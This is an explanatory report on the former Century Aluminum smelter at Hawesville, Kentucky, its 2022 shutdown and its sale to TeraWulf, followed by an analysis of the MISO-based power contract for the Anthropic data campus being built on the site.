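# Hawesville, Kentucky: from aluminum smelter to Anthropic data campus

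## The town, the site and its electricity supply

Hawesville is a town of about 1,000 people on the Ohio River in western Kentucky. An aluminum smelter operated there from 1969 until 2022. In February 2026 the data center developer TeraWulf bought the smelter's site. In July the AI company Anthropic signed a 20-year lease on the Justified Data Campus, which TeraWulf is building in place of the smelter. Kentucky's utility regulator approved the project's power contract in August. When it announced the lease, TeraWulf (2026) expected to open the first part of the campus in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

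### Hancock County

Hawesville is the seat of Hancock County and lies in the north of the county. Lewisport, the county's only other city, is larger. The county had 9,095 people in the 2020 census, according to Google's *Hancock County* panel, and 9,034 in 2024, according to Data USA's *Hancock County, KY* profile. The same profile gives a median household income of $65,464, about 2% lower than a year earlier, and a median home value of $141,200. City-Stats' *Hancock County, KY*, which uses slightly older figures, gives a poverty rate of 15.9% and an unemployment rate of 3.9%.

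About 3,950 of the county's 9,000 residents had jobs in 2024. The smelter employed more than 600 people before it closed, equal to roughly 15% of those with jobs. Some of its staff probably commuted from outside the county, which is small and on a state border, so the smelter's share of the county's own workers was probably lower.

### The site

The old smelter stands on State Route 3543, on a property that Baxtel's *TeraWulf* directory entry lists as 750 acres and SiliconANGLE (2026) as 790. TeraWulf's purchase announcement (2026) counted "more than 250 buildable acres", about a third of the property by either figure. The plans provide for two data center buildings. Some of the construction will be in the Ohio River floodplain, for which the developer has a state permit.

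The property's grid connection sets it apart from other large pieces of riverside land. A smelter needs a great deal of electricity around the clock, and the equipment that supplied this one is still there. Five transmission circuits run to the site at 161 kilovolts (kV), a voltage used to move bulk power between substations and far higher than a home or shop receives. TeraWulf's announcement also listed a substation that was still energized, or live, and about 480 megawatts (MW) of available power. The site has fiber-optic lines as well. SiliconANGLE pointed out that new overhead power lines can take years to build.

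TeraWulf intends to build a new substation for the campus instead of using the smelter's, according to Big Rivers' *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026). The utility will move the five circuits from the old substation to the new one and add two fiber-optic cables for the equipment that protects the lines. It estimates the cost of this work at $3.6 million. Replacing nine circuit breakers, eighteen disconnect switches and other parts at the existing Coleman switchyard, which serves the lines, will cost a further $7.7 million. TeraWulf has to pay for both jobs in advance. The total of $11.3 million is about 0.3% of the $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion that TeraWulf expects to spend on the buildings and permanent infrastructure. A developer starting with an empty field would pay much more for its grid connection and probably wait longer for it.

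### The companies and the public bodies

Century Aluminum, which owned the smelter when it closed, sold the site in February 2026 to TeraWulf, a Nasdaq-listed company from Easton, Maryland. Skibell (2026), in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*, described TeraWulf as one of the country's leading bitcoin miners, now turning to artificial intelligence. The standard company description in TeraWulf's press releases still mentioned bitcoin mining in February but no longer did by July. A subsidiary, Justified DataPower LLC, owns the Hawesville site and buys the power.

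Anthropic, the tenant, is a California company that develops the Claude AI models. TeraWulf will own and run the buildings, and Anthropic will pay for the computers inside them.

Two cooperatives supply the electricity. Big Rivers Electric Corporation, in Owensboro, owns power plants and transmission lines in western Kentucky and sells wholesale power to the local distribution cooperatives that own it. One of these is Kenergy Corp., in Henderson, which has the exclusive right to sell electricity to retail customers in its territory, including the smelter site. Both are non-profits owned by their members, so they have no outside shareholders to absorb losses or take gains from their contracts. They could not simply have turned TeraWulf away, because state law obliges utilities to serve customers in their territories, as TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment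 Cabinet* (2026) points out.

The Kentucky Public Service Commission (the Commission) must approve the terms of that service. It has exclusive jurisdiction over utility rates and service in the state, and it cited this power as the legal basis for its *Order* (2026) opening the Hawesville case. In August 2026 the Commission found the contract's rates "fair, just and reasonable", News From The States reported.

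Hancock County has a more informal say. Its judge/executive, Kentucky's title for the elected head of a county government, is Johnny "Chic" Roberts Jr., who governs alongside four elected magistrates. He wrote to the Commission in support of TeraWulf a week before the Commission ruled.

### How electricity reaches the campus

The campus will get its power from the wholesale market of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the high-voltage grid across much of the central United States. Neither cooperative will generate power for the campus. Power plants offer their output to MISO, which chooses among the offers to meet each hour's demand at the lowest cost the lines allow. The price varies from place to place because lines reach capacity and lose some power along the way. The campus has its own pricing point, or node, which MISO still lists under the smelter's name,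 as "BREC.Century".

Big Rivers will buy power at that node and deliver it over the five circuits. It will sell the power to Kenergy under a wholesale contract that dates from 1977, and Kenergy will resell it to Justified DataPower. The sale goes through Kenergy because Kenergy holds the retail rights. Big Rivers' circuits end at the customer's own equipment, and Big Rivers owns the meter, so the electricity will not pass through Kenergy's distribution lines. The campus will pay Kenergy, which will keep its own charges and pass the rest to Big Rivers. Big Rivers will settle with MISO.

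For the smelter, a Century affiliate obtained power directly through the MISO markets and transferred it to Kenergy for delivery, according to Big Rivers' filing *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026). For TeraWulf, Big Rivers buys the power itself. This is a more common way to serve an industrial customer, but Big Rivers must pay MISO even if the campus fails to pay. Much of the power contract deals with that risk.

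TeraWulf's statement that no Big Rivers generation will serve the data center applies to how the electricity is bought, not to its physical flow. Big Rivers will not set aside any of its plants' output for the campus, and the campus will pay market prices instead of a share of those plants' costs. On a connected grid, electricity from every running plant mixes, so nobody can trace what arrives in Hawesville to one generator. TeraWulf can also ask for a supply outside the MISO markets. In that case, according to Big Rivers' *Response to Commission Staff’s Second Request for Information* (2026), the cooperative must make reasonable efforts to find contracts with individual suppliers, at TeraWulf's cost and risk.

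### Energy, capacity and transmission

A large customer's power bill has separate charges for energy, capacity and transmission. Much of the later argument over who pays which costs depends on the differences between these charges.

Suppliers price energy, the electricity a customer uses, by the megawatt-hour, the amount a one-megawatt load consumes in an hour. If the campus constantly drew 482 MW, the most it may draw, it would use about 11,600 megawatt-hours a day and 4.2 million a year. MISO sets prices for each hour a day ahead. By 6 a.m. on the day before, the campus must send Big Rivers an estimate of its use for each hour, which Big Rivers includes in its bid to MISO. The campus bears the cost, or keeps the benefit, of any difference between its estimated and actual use.

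Capacity is a commitment that enough generation will be available when demand peaks, such as on the hottest afternoon or the coldest morning of the year. Customers pay for it separately from the electricity they use. MISO's Planning Resource Auction covers a year starting on June 1 and sets a capacity price for each season. Big Rivers has to secure enough capacity to cover the campus's expected peak demand, line losses and a reserve margin in case plants break down. The charge is that quantity multiplied by the auction price, and it stays fixed through the season however much electricity the campus uses.

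The states, rather than MISO, have the main responsibility for ensuring that the region has enough power plants, according to NASUCA (2026), the association of state utility consumer advocates. MISO's auction and reserve margin support the states in this. NASUCA also cites a 2026 survey that projects adequate capacity in the MISO region for the next five years, despite fast growth in demand. Prices can still be high in a given season, and the campus will have to pay whatever price the auction sets.

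Big Rivers charges for transmission, the use of the high-voltage lines, at a rate set in its federally approved tariff. It multiplies that rate by the customer's reserved megawatts or its peak use that month, whichever is higher. The campus would therefore pay for its full reservation even in a month when its computers were idle. Big Rivers expects this charge to bring in more than $10 million in the first year.

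Transmission is a small part of TeraWulf's electricity bill. The company estimates that a 3% local school tax on its electricity purchases will raise about $7 million a year at full operation, which implies purchases of roughly $230 million. Most of that must be for energy and capacity, whose prices vary with the market. The estimate depends on TeraWulf's assumptions about MISO prices, and a few seasons of high prices would raise it considerably.

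Shortages can happen even when capacity has been paid for. Plants fail, fuel runs short, and storms can raise demand and knock out generators on the same day. Grid operators such as MISO then declare an energy emergency alert, which has three levels. At level 1, every available plant is already committed and the operator is worried about its reserves. At level 2, the operator can no longer meet expected demand normally and takes emergency measures, such as calling on customers who have agreed to use less. At level 3, supply falls short and the operator orders rotating blackouts to keep the wider system from failing. The power contract allows the cooperatives to order the campus to reduce its use at level 3, which utilities call curtailment, before they cut off any households.

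### Why the campus is both 482 MW and 401 MW

Some descriptions of the campus give its size as 482 MW and others as 401 MW. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The power contract lets the campus draw up to 482 MW from the grid, the same amount of transmission capacity that Big Rivers kept available at the site after the smelter closed. TeraWulf often rounds this to 480 MW. Of that power, 401 MW is available to the computers themselves, which the industry calls the critical IT load. Anthropic has leased all of it. TeraWulf's *Our Sites* page gives both figures, with "up to 480 MW of gross data center capacity" in the text and 401 MW of critical IT capacity in the table beside it.

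The difference of 81 MW covers everything else on the property. Cooling accounts for much of it, because computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which pumps and fans must carry outdoors. Transformers and power supplies also lose some electricity before it reaches the machines. The ratio of 482 to 401 is about 1.2, so at full use each megawatt of computing needs about 0.2 MW of support.

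The ratio resembles power usage effectiveness, a common measure of data center efficiency, but it compares two upper limits, whereas power usage effectiveness normally compares energy use over a whole year. The connection has to be large enough for the hottest days, when cooling uses the most power. In mild weather the campus may well need less than 0.2 MW of support for each megawatt of computing.

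In a June 2026 filing, TeraWulf described buildings with about 370 MW of computing capacity, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. Less than four weeks later, it announced the lease for 401 MW. The limit on the grid connection had not changed, so the extra 31 MW presumably came from a design with less overhead or a thinner safety margin. TeraWulf's energy plan of August 14 nevertheless repeated the 370 MW figure. The company's published cost range of $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion is consistent with both figures. At its assumed $9.5 million to $10.0 million per megawatt, 370 MW would cost between $3.5 billion and $3.7 billion, and 401 MW between $3.8 billion and $4.0 billion. The better number to use is 401 MW, because the lease is the later and firmer commitment.

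The distinction also matters when comparing the campus with other users of electricity. Skibell likened the 400 MW or so that Anthropic will get to the load of a medium-size city, but the demand on the grid could be a fifth higher. Very little of that power could come from anywhere else. TeraWulf told the Commission's staff that it would keep 10 MW of temporary generators across the two buildings, about 2% of the full load, to run network rooms and building systems in an emergency. It may install larger generators only if Big Rivers agrees.

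## The smelter, its closure and its sale, 1969 to February 2026

### How a smelter uses electricity

Smelting separates aluminum from the oxygen in alumina, a white powder that refineries make from bauxite ore. At the smelter, workers feed the alumina into pots, which are steel vessels lined with carbon that hold a bath of molten salt at about 950°C. Carbon blocks called anodes hang from above and carry a strong electric current into the bath, where it splits the dissolved alumina. The oxygen combines with carbon from the anodes and escapes as carbon dioxide. Liquid aluminum sinks to the bottom, where workers siphon it off. A smelter connects its pots in long rows, called potlines, so the same current flows through every pot in a row. Hawesville had five potlines.

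The current also keeps the bath hot. If it stops for long, the metal hardens in the pots, and restarting them is expensive and slow, "if a restart is possible at all", in the words of Century Aluminum's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025). A smelter therefore cannot simply shut down during the hours when power is expensive. When the Kentucky Public Service Commission reviewed Hawesville's power supply in 2013, the plant needed 482 MW around the clock. Its load factor, the ratio of average to maximum use, was 98%.

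That comes to about 4.1 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. At the plant's full capacity of 250,000 tonnes, each tonne of aluminum took about 16.6 MWh, more than an average American household uses in a year and a half. The world average for smelting is about 14 MWh. The Hawesville figure, however, covers the whole site, including the shop that made the anodes. The power cost $206 million a year in 2013, or roughly $50 per MWh, and made up almost 40% of the cost of producing the metal.

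At full production, Hawesville drew 482 MW year-round, so a rise of $10 per MWh in the price of electricity would have cost it about $42 million a year, or about $170 per tonne of aluminum. Wittbecker (2022), in *CRU Aluminum*, gave metal prices for 2018 to 2021 that average about $2,440 per tonne, including the premium that American buyers pay, so the increase would have taken about 7% of revenue. It would also have equaled about $67,000 a year for each of the 628 people who worked at the smelter in 2022.

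A smelter cannot raise its prices to cover the increase because trading on the London Metal Exchange sets the world price of aluminum, regardless of what any one plant pays for power. Some power contracts reduce this problem by linking the price of power to the price of aluminum. About 70% of the power for Century's smelter in Iceland is priced this way, according to Century Aluminum, so the plant's power bill tends to fall when its revenue does. Hawesville had no such protection in its last nine years of operation.

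### Owners, output and workforce

National Southwire Aluminum began smelting at Hawesville in 1969, according to EPA's *NPL Site Narrative for National Southwire Aluminum Co* (1994). National Steel and Southwire, a Georgia wire and cable maker, founded the company. Wood Mackenzie's *Hawesville aluminium smelter* dates the plant to 1970, perhaps because regular production began then. Next door, Big Rivers opened the three coal-fired units of its Coleman Station between 1969 and 1972. Together they could produce 443 MW, nearly as much as the smelter later used.

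The smelter also left pollution. Used pot linings contain cyanide, and the company dumped them in a clay-lined pond. In 1979 it found that the pond was leaking, and in 1985 it found cyanide in one of three wells that supplied drinking water to more than 1,000 employees. It then stopped using the wells. The EPA later detected cyanide, arsenic, lead and nickel in groundwater and ditch sediment on the site. In 1994 the agency put the site on its National Priorities List, which covers the country's most serious hazardous waste sites.

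Southwire sold the smelter in 2001 for $450 million but kept a nearby mill that made aluminum rod and cable, GlobeSt's *California firm buys Kentucky aluminum plant* (2001) reported. Century Aluminum acquired 80% of the smelter that year and the remaining 20% in 2003, according to its *Our History*. The plant then had 800 workers and could make 237,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, most of it high-purity. Four of the five potlines could make high-purity metal, which is used in military aircraft and naval vessels. In 2022, Century described Hawesville as North America's largest producer of military-grade aluminum.

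Employment fell from more than 1,000 in the mid-1980s to almost 700 in 2013 and 628 in 2022. It also rose and fell with the aluminum price. When the price collapsed in 2015, Century laid off hundreds of people and shut three potlines. The Trump administration put a 10% tariff on imported aluminum in 2018, and that April Century planned a return to full production, according to Area Development's *Century Aluminum Brings Hawesville, Kentucky, Smelter to Full Production* (2018). It reopened two of the three lines in 2019. The plant was still running at about 80% of capacity, or 195,000 tonnes a year, when it closed.

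### The move to market power in 2013

Until 1998, Big Rivers supplied all of the smelter's power through the local cooperative. Big Rivers then emerged from bankruptcy by leasing its power plants to an affiliate of Louisville Gas & Electric. Under this arrangement, the smelter bought about 70% of its power at fixed prices from another affiliate of that company and the rest on the market. The smelter's operator planned to buy all of its power on the market after 2010 because it expected market power to be cheaper by then.

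That forecast was wrong. By late 2007, the smelter was paying $50 to $60 per MWh for power bought on the market, compared with about $25 for its fixed-price power. Century therefore supported a deal, completed in July 2009, in which Big Rivers took back its plants and agreed to supply most of the smelter's power until the end of 2023.

Market prices then fell below the price in the new contract. The contract allowed Century to leave on 12 months' notice if it decided to stop smelting, and Century gave that notice on August 20, 2012. The next month, it began talks with the two cooperatives about a different power supply. Under the agreements they reached in June 2013, Kenergy would buy the smelter's power on the wholesale market, with Big Rivers acting for it in MISO, and Century would pay what the power cost. Kentucky Industrial Utility Customers (KIUC), a group of large power users, estimated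 that the change would cut Century's annual bill by 30%, or $61.2 million, which implies a new price of about $35 per MWh.

The change also threatened the reliability of the smelter's power supply. Big Rivers planned to idle Coleman, one of its most expensive plants, once it lost the smelter as a buyer. MISO found that without Coleman, only 338 MW of the smelter's supply could be guaranteed and anything above that might be interrupted. Century agreed to pay the cost of keeping Coleman available until the end of May 2014, and meanwhile installed equipment to help the smelter withstand interruptions.

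The state attorney general argued that the arrangement illegally deregulated power for a single customer. The Kentucky Public Service Commission disagreed, because Kenergy would remain the seller. KIUC supported the agreements but wanted Century to help pay for the power plants it was leaving behind. It argued that Big Rivers had sized its system to serve the smelter, so Century should pay a "market access charge" if the smelter became profitable again. Century replied that the 2009 contract had no exit fee, that the smelter would only break even at first with power at market prices, and that it needed any later profits for overdue investment.

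The Commission sided with Century in August 2013 and approved the agreements without the charge. Whether this was a good bargain for other customers depends on what Century would have done otherwise. If it would have closed the smelter, the other customers would have lost its payments for Big Rivers' power plants anyway, and a running smelter at least kept almost 700 jobs and paid an estimated $7.7 million a year for transmission. If Century would have stayed at the old price, or with a modest charge, the other customers gave up a great deal. The Commission could not know for certain, and Century had a strong reason to sound ready to leave. But its threat was probably credible, because the company had given formal notice, and aluminum prices two years later were low enough to shut most of the plant even with power at market prices.

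### The costs left with other customers

Big Rivers soon lost a second smelter, at Sebree in Henderson County, which Century had just bought from Rio Tinto Alcan. Together the two plants had used 850 MW, more than half of Big Rivers' load, according to an application by Big Rivers (2026). The cooperative still had to pay for power plants it had built or kept partly to serve the smelters.

Big Rivers first asked its other customers for more money. KIUC (2013) calculated that the increases Big Rivers wanted after the two departures would raise large industrial customers' rates by 110% and rural customers' retail rates by 72%. The Commission granted less. The Associated Press (2014) reported that in the case over the Sebree smelter, the Commission approved an increase of more than $36 million, or about 14%, which was roughly half the request. Reserve funds covered the increase until the following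 year, after which it added about $15 a month to the average household's bill.

Big Rivers also cut costs and looked for new buyers. It took Coleman offline in May 2014, mainly because Hawesville had switched to buying power on the market, according to Coal Age's *Kentucky's Wilson plant will continue to run*. It nearly idled its Wilson plant too, but found enough other sales to keep it open. A Nucor steel mill that opened in Meade County in 2023 replaced some of the lost demand.

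The remaining costs became regulatory assets, which are past costs that the Commission lets Big Rivers put on its books and recover from customers over later years. Big Rivers calls this group the Smelter Loss Mitigation Regulatory Assets. Its *Post Hearing Brief* lists Coleman's costs and deferred depreciation among them, along with the costs of retiring another plant, Station Two. Depreciation spreads a plant's cost over its working life, so deferring it meant that customers would pay later for a plant that no longer ran.

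The delay helped customers in the short run but left Big Rivers financially weak. Its federal lender required at least two investment-grade credit ratings, which Big Rivers did not have. Big Rivers applied in 2020 to start paying down the smelter costs, mainly to restore those ratings, according to a later order of the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026). Big Rivers, KIUC and the attorney general settled that case, and the Commission approved the settlement with changes in June 2020. Under the terms described in *Joint Recommendations and Motion for Decision on the Existing Record*, Big Rivers would recover the costs without raising base rates, retire Coleman, and use 80% of its spare equity to reduce the balance. Other customers still bear the cost, because that money could otherwise have gone toward lower bills.

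The settlement provides for annual reports through 2043. In 2025 the Commission let Big Rivers put an extra $4.2 million toward the smelter costs, and in February 2026 the cooperative asked to add another $5 million. Big Rivers (2026) reported total regulatory assets of about $361 million at the end of 2025, although some of these are unrelated to the smelters. The TeraWulf contract may speed up repayment of the smelter costs, since part of any extra margin Big Rivers earns goes toward them.

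### The shutdown of 2022

For several years, buying power on the market worked well for Century. Wittbecker, an adviser at the commodities consultancy CRU, gave the yearly average prices at the Indiana Hub, the regional trading point where Century bought its power a day ahead. The last column is each price multiplied by the 16.6 MWh needed to make a tonne of aluminum at Hawesville, excluding capacity and transmission charges.

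| Period | Price per MWh | Energy cost per tonne of aluminum |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $41.68 | about $690 |
| 2019 | $38.85 | about $640 |
| 2020 | $29.37 | about $490 |
| 2021 | $58.08 | about $960 |
| June 2022 | over $200 | over $3,300 |

The 2022 figure is the price at the time of the shutdown, so comparing it with yearly averages overstates the difference. Still, at $200 per MWh, the electricity needed to make a tonne of aluminum cost more than the average price of a tonne over the previous four years. At the smelter's 2022 output, a full year of electricity at that price would have cost about $650 million, compared with about $135 million at the average price for 2018 to 2021.

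On June 22, 2022, Century Aluminum (2022) announced that it would start idling the plant within days. Its chief executive, Jesse Gary, said the cost of power to run Hawesville had "more than tripled the historical average in a very short period". He expected prices to return to normal within a year and the shutdown to last nine to twelve months. The layoff notice covered 628 employees, including 504 United Steelworkers members, according to the Owensboro Times' *Century Aluminum laying off 628 employees, curtailing Hawesville operations for 9-12 months* (2022). Century wrote that it would prepare the plant for a restart during the shutdown and later restore production to previous levels.

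The smelter was Hancock County's second-largest employer, and Roberts, the judge/executive, said that Century had given him no assurance that the plant would reopen, according to Associated Press' *Kentucky aluminum plant cuts off production, lays off 600 workers* (2022). Wittbecker estimated that the closure removed about 22% of American production of primary aluminum, which is made from ore rather than scrap.

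In 2022 Century blamed the Russian war in Ukraine for the rise in power prices that closed Hawesville. Its annual report for 2025 instead attributed the rise to extreme weather across the United States in 2022. The report also mentioned falling aluminum prices. These causes could all have contributed, but each could hurt the smelter only because it bought power at short-term prices and sold metal at world prices. Wittbecker partly blamed utilities, which he said had refused to offer Century competitive long-term power because they could earn more from retail customers.

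Market power prices do not fully explain the closure, because the Sebree smelter also bought its power at market prices and Century kept it running. The company said only that each plant's circumstances were unique. Hawesville may have had higher costs or less protection against price spikes, and the underinvestment that Century described in 2013 would have made the plant harder to justify keeping open.

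### The idle years

Power prices fell, as Gary had predicted. The Indiana Hub price averaged $37 per MWh in January 2023 and $29 in the first part of February, according to Statementdog's earnings call transcript, *Century Aluminum Co (CENX) 2022 Q4*. Both were below the average for 2018 to 2021. But Century did not restart the smelter. S&P Global reported that in May 2023 Gary said "we need everything to align" and that he was waiting for power and aluminum prices to become less volatile.

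Lower power prices alone did not justify restarting the smelter, because the restart itself would have cost about $40 million by Wittbecker's estimate. Spread over one year's production at the 2022 rate, that was equivalent to paying an extra $12 per MWh for power. Century would also have risked spending the money and then facing another price spike. Century warns in its annual report that a restart normally requires market conditions "significantly better" than those at the time of the shutdown, so conditions good enough to keep a smelter running may not be good enough to reopen one.

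The market price of alumina also rose, from an average of $343 per tonne in 2023 to $805 in December 2024, according to Century Aluminum. Making a tonne of aluminum takes almost two tonnes of alumina. Century buys some of its alumina at prices linked to the aluminum price, so it did not bear the whole increase, but this was a poor time to start needing much more of it.

By the time of Century's 2025 report, the United States had a 50% tariff on certain aluminum imports, five times the rate that had helped to reopen potlines at Hawesville in 2019. Century responded by expanding production, but in August 2025 it chose to restart idle capacity at its Mt. Holly smelter in South Carolina instead of Hawesville. Mt. Holly was already running at 75% of capacity, and in October Century finalized an extension of its power agreement with the state-owned utility there through 2031. Reopening Hawesville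 would have meant restarting the whole plant and hiring hundreds of workers, without a comparable power contract.

The Hawesville smelter did not restart in 2025, although one radio report says it did. Century Aluminum told investors that when the plant was sold, it had been "fully curtailed since 2022". Century's entire 2025 output of 638,000 tonnes came from Iceland, Sebree and Mt. Holly. Big Rivers, which would have delivered the power for a restart, told the Commission in April 2026 that the smelter had been closed since 2022. The error may have come from confusing Hawesville with Mt. Holly.

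### The new smelter goes to Oklahoma

While Hawesville was idle, Kentucky hoped to win a new smelter that Century planned to build with federal support. Fastmarkets' *Century Aluminum to build green aluminium smelter in the US* described the plan in 2024, when only four primary smelters still operated in the country. "Green" meant making aluminum with lower emissions, which depends heavily on the source of power. In January 2025 Century signed an agreement with the Department of Energy for up to $500 million.

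Century chose Oklahoma instead. On January 26, 2026, it announced a joint development agreement with Emirates Global Aluminium for a new plant at Inola. Emirates Global Aluminium would own 60% and Century 40%. The partners plan to produce 750,000 tonnes a year, more than all the primary aluminum the United States makes now. Century intends to use the federal money on the plant.

Hawesville's existing connection could not have supplied a plant making 750,000 tonnes of aluminum a year. At the old smelter's rate of use, that output would need about 1,400 MW, almost three times the 482 MW the site can receive. A modern smelter would use less power per tonne, but its total demand would still be far above the site's limit. The limit at Hawesville does not explain why Century chose not to build elsewhere in Kentucky.

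Century had lined up a site, a partner and federal money for the Oklahoma smelter, but still could not commit to it without an acceptable price for electricity. In its annual report, Century said it expected construction to start by the end of 2026, but only if it completed the engineering and agreed on a long-term power contract with Public Service Company of Oklahoma. The partners had not yet made a final decision to invest. According to MarketBeat's summary of a February 2026 earnings call, that decision depended on power and financing.

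### The terms of the sale

Century sold Hawesville on February 2, 2026, a week after the Oklahoma announcement. According to Century Aluminum's *Form 8-K* filing (2026), TeraWulf's subsidiary Justified DataPower bought about 750 acres for $200 million in cash and a 6.8% stake in Raylan Data Holdings, the TeraWulf affiliate that is to develop and own the data center.

The stake is "non-dilutive", so it should stay at 6.8% even if Raylan issues more shares. Century does not have to contribute capital and will take no part in financing, building or running the data center, so it can benefit if the project succeeds without paying for cost overruns. One year after the data center begins operating, Century gains the right to make Raylan buy back the stake. The stake's value is hard to estimate because Raylan's owners share only what remains after it has paid its lenders.

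The cash alone comes to about $267,000 per acre, far more than rural land in Kentucky normally costs. The cash price per megawatt of grid connection, about $415,000, is probably the better measure, because a data center could use the power lines but not the old pots.

Century may still have obligations at the site. In the sale contract, each side agreed to compensate the other for certain liabilities, within limits. Century also warned investors that environmental law can require it to pay for cleaning up properties it used to own. The union contract at Hawesville, which had stayed in force while the smelter was idle, ended on February 13, eleven days after the sale.

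### Smelters, data centers and the price of power

The sale fits a wider argument that data centers are outbidding metal producers for electricity. A data center earns much more per megawatt-hour, so it can pay power prices that would close a smelter. At 2018 to 2021 prices, Hawesville's metal brought in about $147 of revenue per MWh, which had to cover alumina, anodes and labor as well as power. Skibell put Anthropic's 20-year lease at $19 billion. If the campus constantly uses its full 482 MW, the rent is about $225 per MWh, not counting anything Anthropic earns from its computers.

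The same $10 price rise matters less to the new user. TeraWulf expects its tenant to invest more than $10 billion in the campus, according to Big Rivers. If the equipment lasts five years, that investment comes to at least $2 billion a year, and an extra $42 million for power adds about 2%. The rise took about 7% of the smelter's revenue, which could be its whole profit.

The Hawesville smelter, though, had been idle for more than three years, so TeraWulf did not take power away from a working plant. Century could have bought market power for it at any time. American primary aluminum production had also fallen from 3.8 million tonnes in 1999 to less than 0.9 million in 2023, mostly before the AI boom. But by selling to TeraWulf, Century did give up the possibility of a restart. Once a buyer would pay $200 million for the site, keeping it idle in the hope of better aluminum prices meant forgoing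 that money.

Data centers compete for power more directly with new smelters, which need large, long-term contracts at low prices. A utility with limited generation has little reason to accept a low price from a smelter if a data center will pay more. This could make the Oklahoma project harder to complete, even though Century plans to put some of the money from Hawesville into it.

Century argues that the sale will help it produce more aluminum in the United States, and it plans to spend much of the cash on Mt. Holly and the new smelter. The company also said in *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* (2026) that its minority stake reflected a continuing interest in the site's productive reuse and in long-term benefits to the community. The sale is easy to understand as a business decision because Century exchanged a plant that had produced nothing since 2022 for cash and a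 share in a data center.

The benefit to American aluminum production is less certain. Hawesville could make 250,000 tonnes a year, while the Mt. Holly restart adds only about 57,500. Century began that restart six months before the sale, so it might well have gone ahead without the sale. The gain in production depends mainly on the Oklahoma smelter, which would have three times Hawesville's capacity if Century and its partner build it.

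## The power contract of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, less than seven weeks after buying the smelter site, TeraWulf's subsidiary Justified DataPower signed a contract with Big Rivers and Kenergy for up to 482 MW of electricity. The contract, which TeraWulf later attached to its energy plan, requires the campus to pay the cost of its power on the MISO market, a transmission charge and a fixed adder for each cooperative. According to Big Rivers, the Commission had recently approved contracts of the same kind for another large customer, Block Mining.

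Big Rivers does not have to supply the campus from its own power plants, its federal hydropower or any solar power it buys, and it does not need to build a plant for TeraWulf. If its 1977 wholesale contract with Kenergy ended, Kenergy would have to find another company to buy power from MISO for the campus.

The contract could take effect only after the Commission, MISO and the Rural Utilities Service, a federal agency that lends to electric cooperatives, approved it. Big Rivers also had to secure the transmission rights that Century held, and the campus had to take over or replace two of the smelter's agreements, one on curtailment and one on the relays that protect the lines. Any party may withdraw if these conditions remain unmet after 18 months, on September 20, 2027. In a May 2026 motion, TeraWulf (2026) said it planned to start drawing power that month and reach 482 MW by the end of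 2027.

The contract's prices apply from the month after TeraWulf declares construction complete or the campus's demand passes 50 MW, whichever comes first. Until then the campus pays the standard industrial rate. Since 50 MW is about a tenth of the full load, the campus will probably start paying for all 482 MW of transmission when many of its computers have yet to be installed.

### Energy at hourly prices

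The campus pays MISO's day-ahead price for the electricity it expects to use in each hour, and the real-time price for any difference. Suppose it estimates 450 MW for an hour when the day-ahead price is $40 per MWh. If it then uses 470 MW and the real-time price is $60, it pays $18,000 for the first 450 MWh and $1,200 for the other 20. If it uses only 430 MW, it in effect sells 20 MWh back at $60, reducing its cost to $16,800.

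Big Rivers will help the campus plan by sending it estimates of hourly prices for the next seven days. The campus also pays MISO's smaller charges, including congestion costs and "uplift", which MISO collects to compensate power plants that it ordered to run at a loss.

Power prices can rise sharply in bad weather. Big Rivers calculated that 482 MW would have cost $9,981,718.72 over the most expensive 48 hours of winter 2025–26, during Winter Storm Fern. The figure appears in the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Commission Staff's Second Request for Information to Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026). It equals about $431 per MWh, roughly eight times the average power cost implied by TeraWulf's own yearly estimate. The full bill would probably have been higher, because the staff understood the figure to cover only day-ahead energy and asked Big Rivers to add uplift, transmission,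 the adders and other charges.

Big Rivers is not required to buy power in advance to protect the campus from such prices. Big Rivers says it will do so only if TeraWulf asks, and TeraWulf would also bear the cost and risk of those purchases.

### The cost of capacity

The contract bases the capacity charge on MISO's auction price for Zone 6, which covers Indiana and part of Kentucky. By October 1 each year, the campus must estimate its peak demand for every season of the year that starts the following June, a period 8 to 20 months ahead.

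MISO has not yet held the auction that will set the first prices the campus pays, for the year starting in June 2027. To give a sense of scale, the table uses Zone 6 prices for June 2025 to May 2026, the latest of three years of capacity prices that Big Rivers used to model TeraWulf's bills. The table covers 482 MW and leaves out line losses and the reserve margin, which the campus also pays for.

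| Season | Price per MW per day | Cost for 482 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Summer (June to August) | $666.50 | $29.6 million |
| Fall (September to November) | $91.60 | $4.0 million |
| Winter (December to February) | $33.20 | $1.4 million |
| Spring (March to May) | $69.88 | $3.1 million |
| Whole year | $217 on average | $38.1 million |

If losses and reserves added 10% to the quantity, the yearly cost would be about $42 million. The year before, when no seasonal price in Zone 6 was above $35, 482 MW would have cost about $3.5 million, so the charge can rise more than tenfold from one year to the next.

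Summer made up more than three-quarters of the cost in 2025–26. At those prices, the campus could have saved about $3.1 million by lowering its summer estimate by 50 MW. Cooling needs the most power in summer and would be hard to cut, so the campus would probably have to run fewer computers on the hottest days.

### Transmission and the adders

Big Rivers redacted the adder rates from the public version of the contract, but it estimated that its own adder will bring in more than $15 million a year at first and Kenergy's more than $1 million. Dividing $15 million by 12 months and 482,000 kilowatts (kW) gives about $2.59 per kW per month. The $10 million a year that Big Rivers expects from transmission comes to about $1.73 per kW per month.

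The next table lists these charges with the rest of the bill. The $230 million total comes from TeraWulf's estimate of the school tax on its electricity, and the energy figure is that total minus the other charges. The last column assumes the campus uses a constant 482 MW.

| Charge | Cost per year | Per kW per month | Per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Rivers' adder | $15 million | $2.59 | $3.55 |
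| Kenergy's adder | $1 million | $0.17 | $0.24 |
| Transmission | $10 million | $1.73 | $2.37 |
| Capacity at 2025–26 prices | $38 million | $6.59 | $9.03 |
| Energy and other market charges | $166 million | $28.70 | $39 |
| Total | $230 million | $39.76 | $54 |

TeraWulf did not state which market prices it had assumed, so the energy figure is only a rough estimate.

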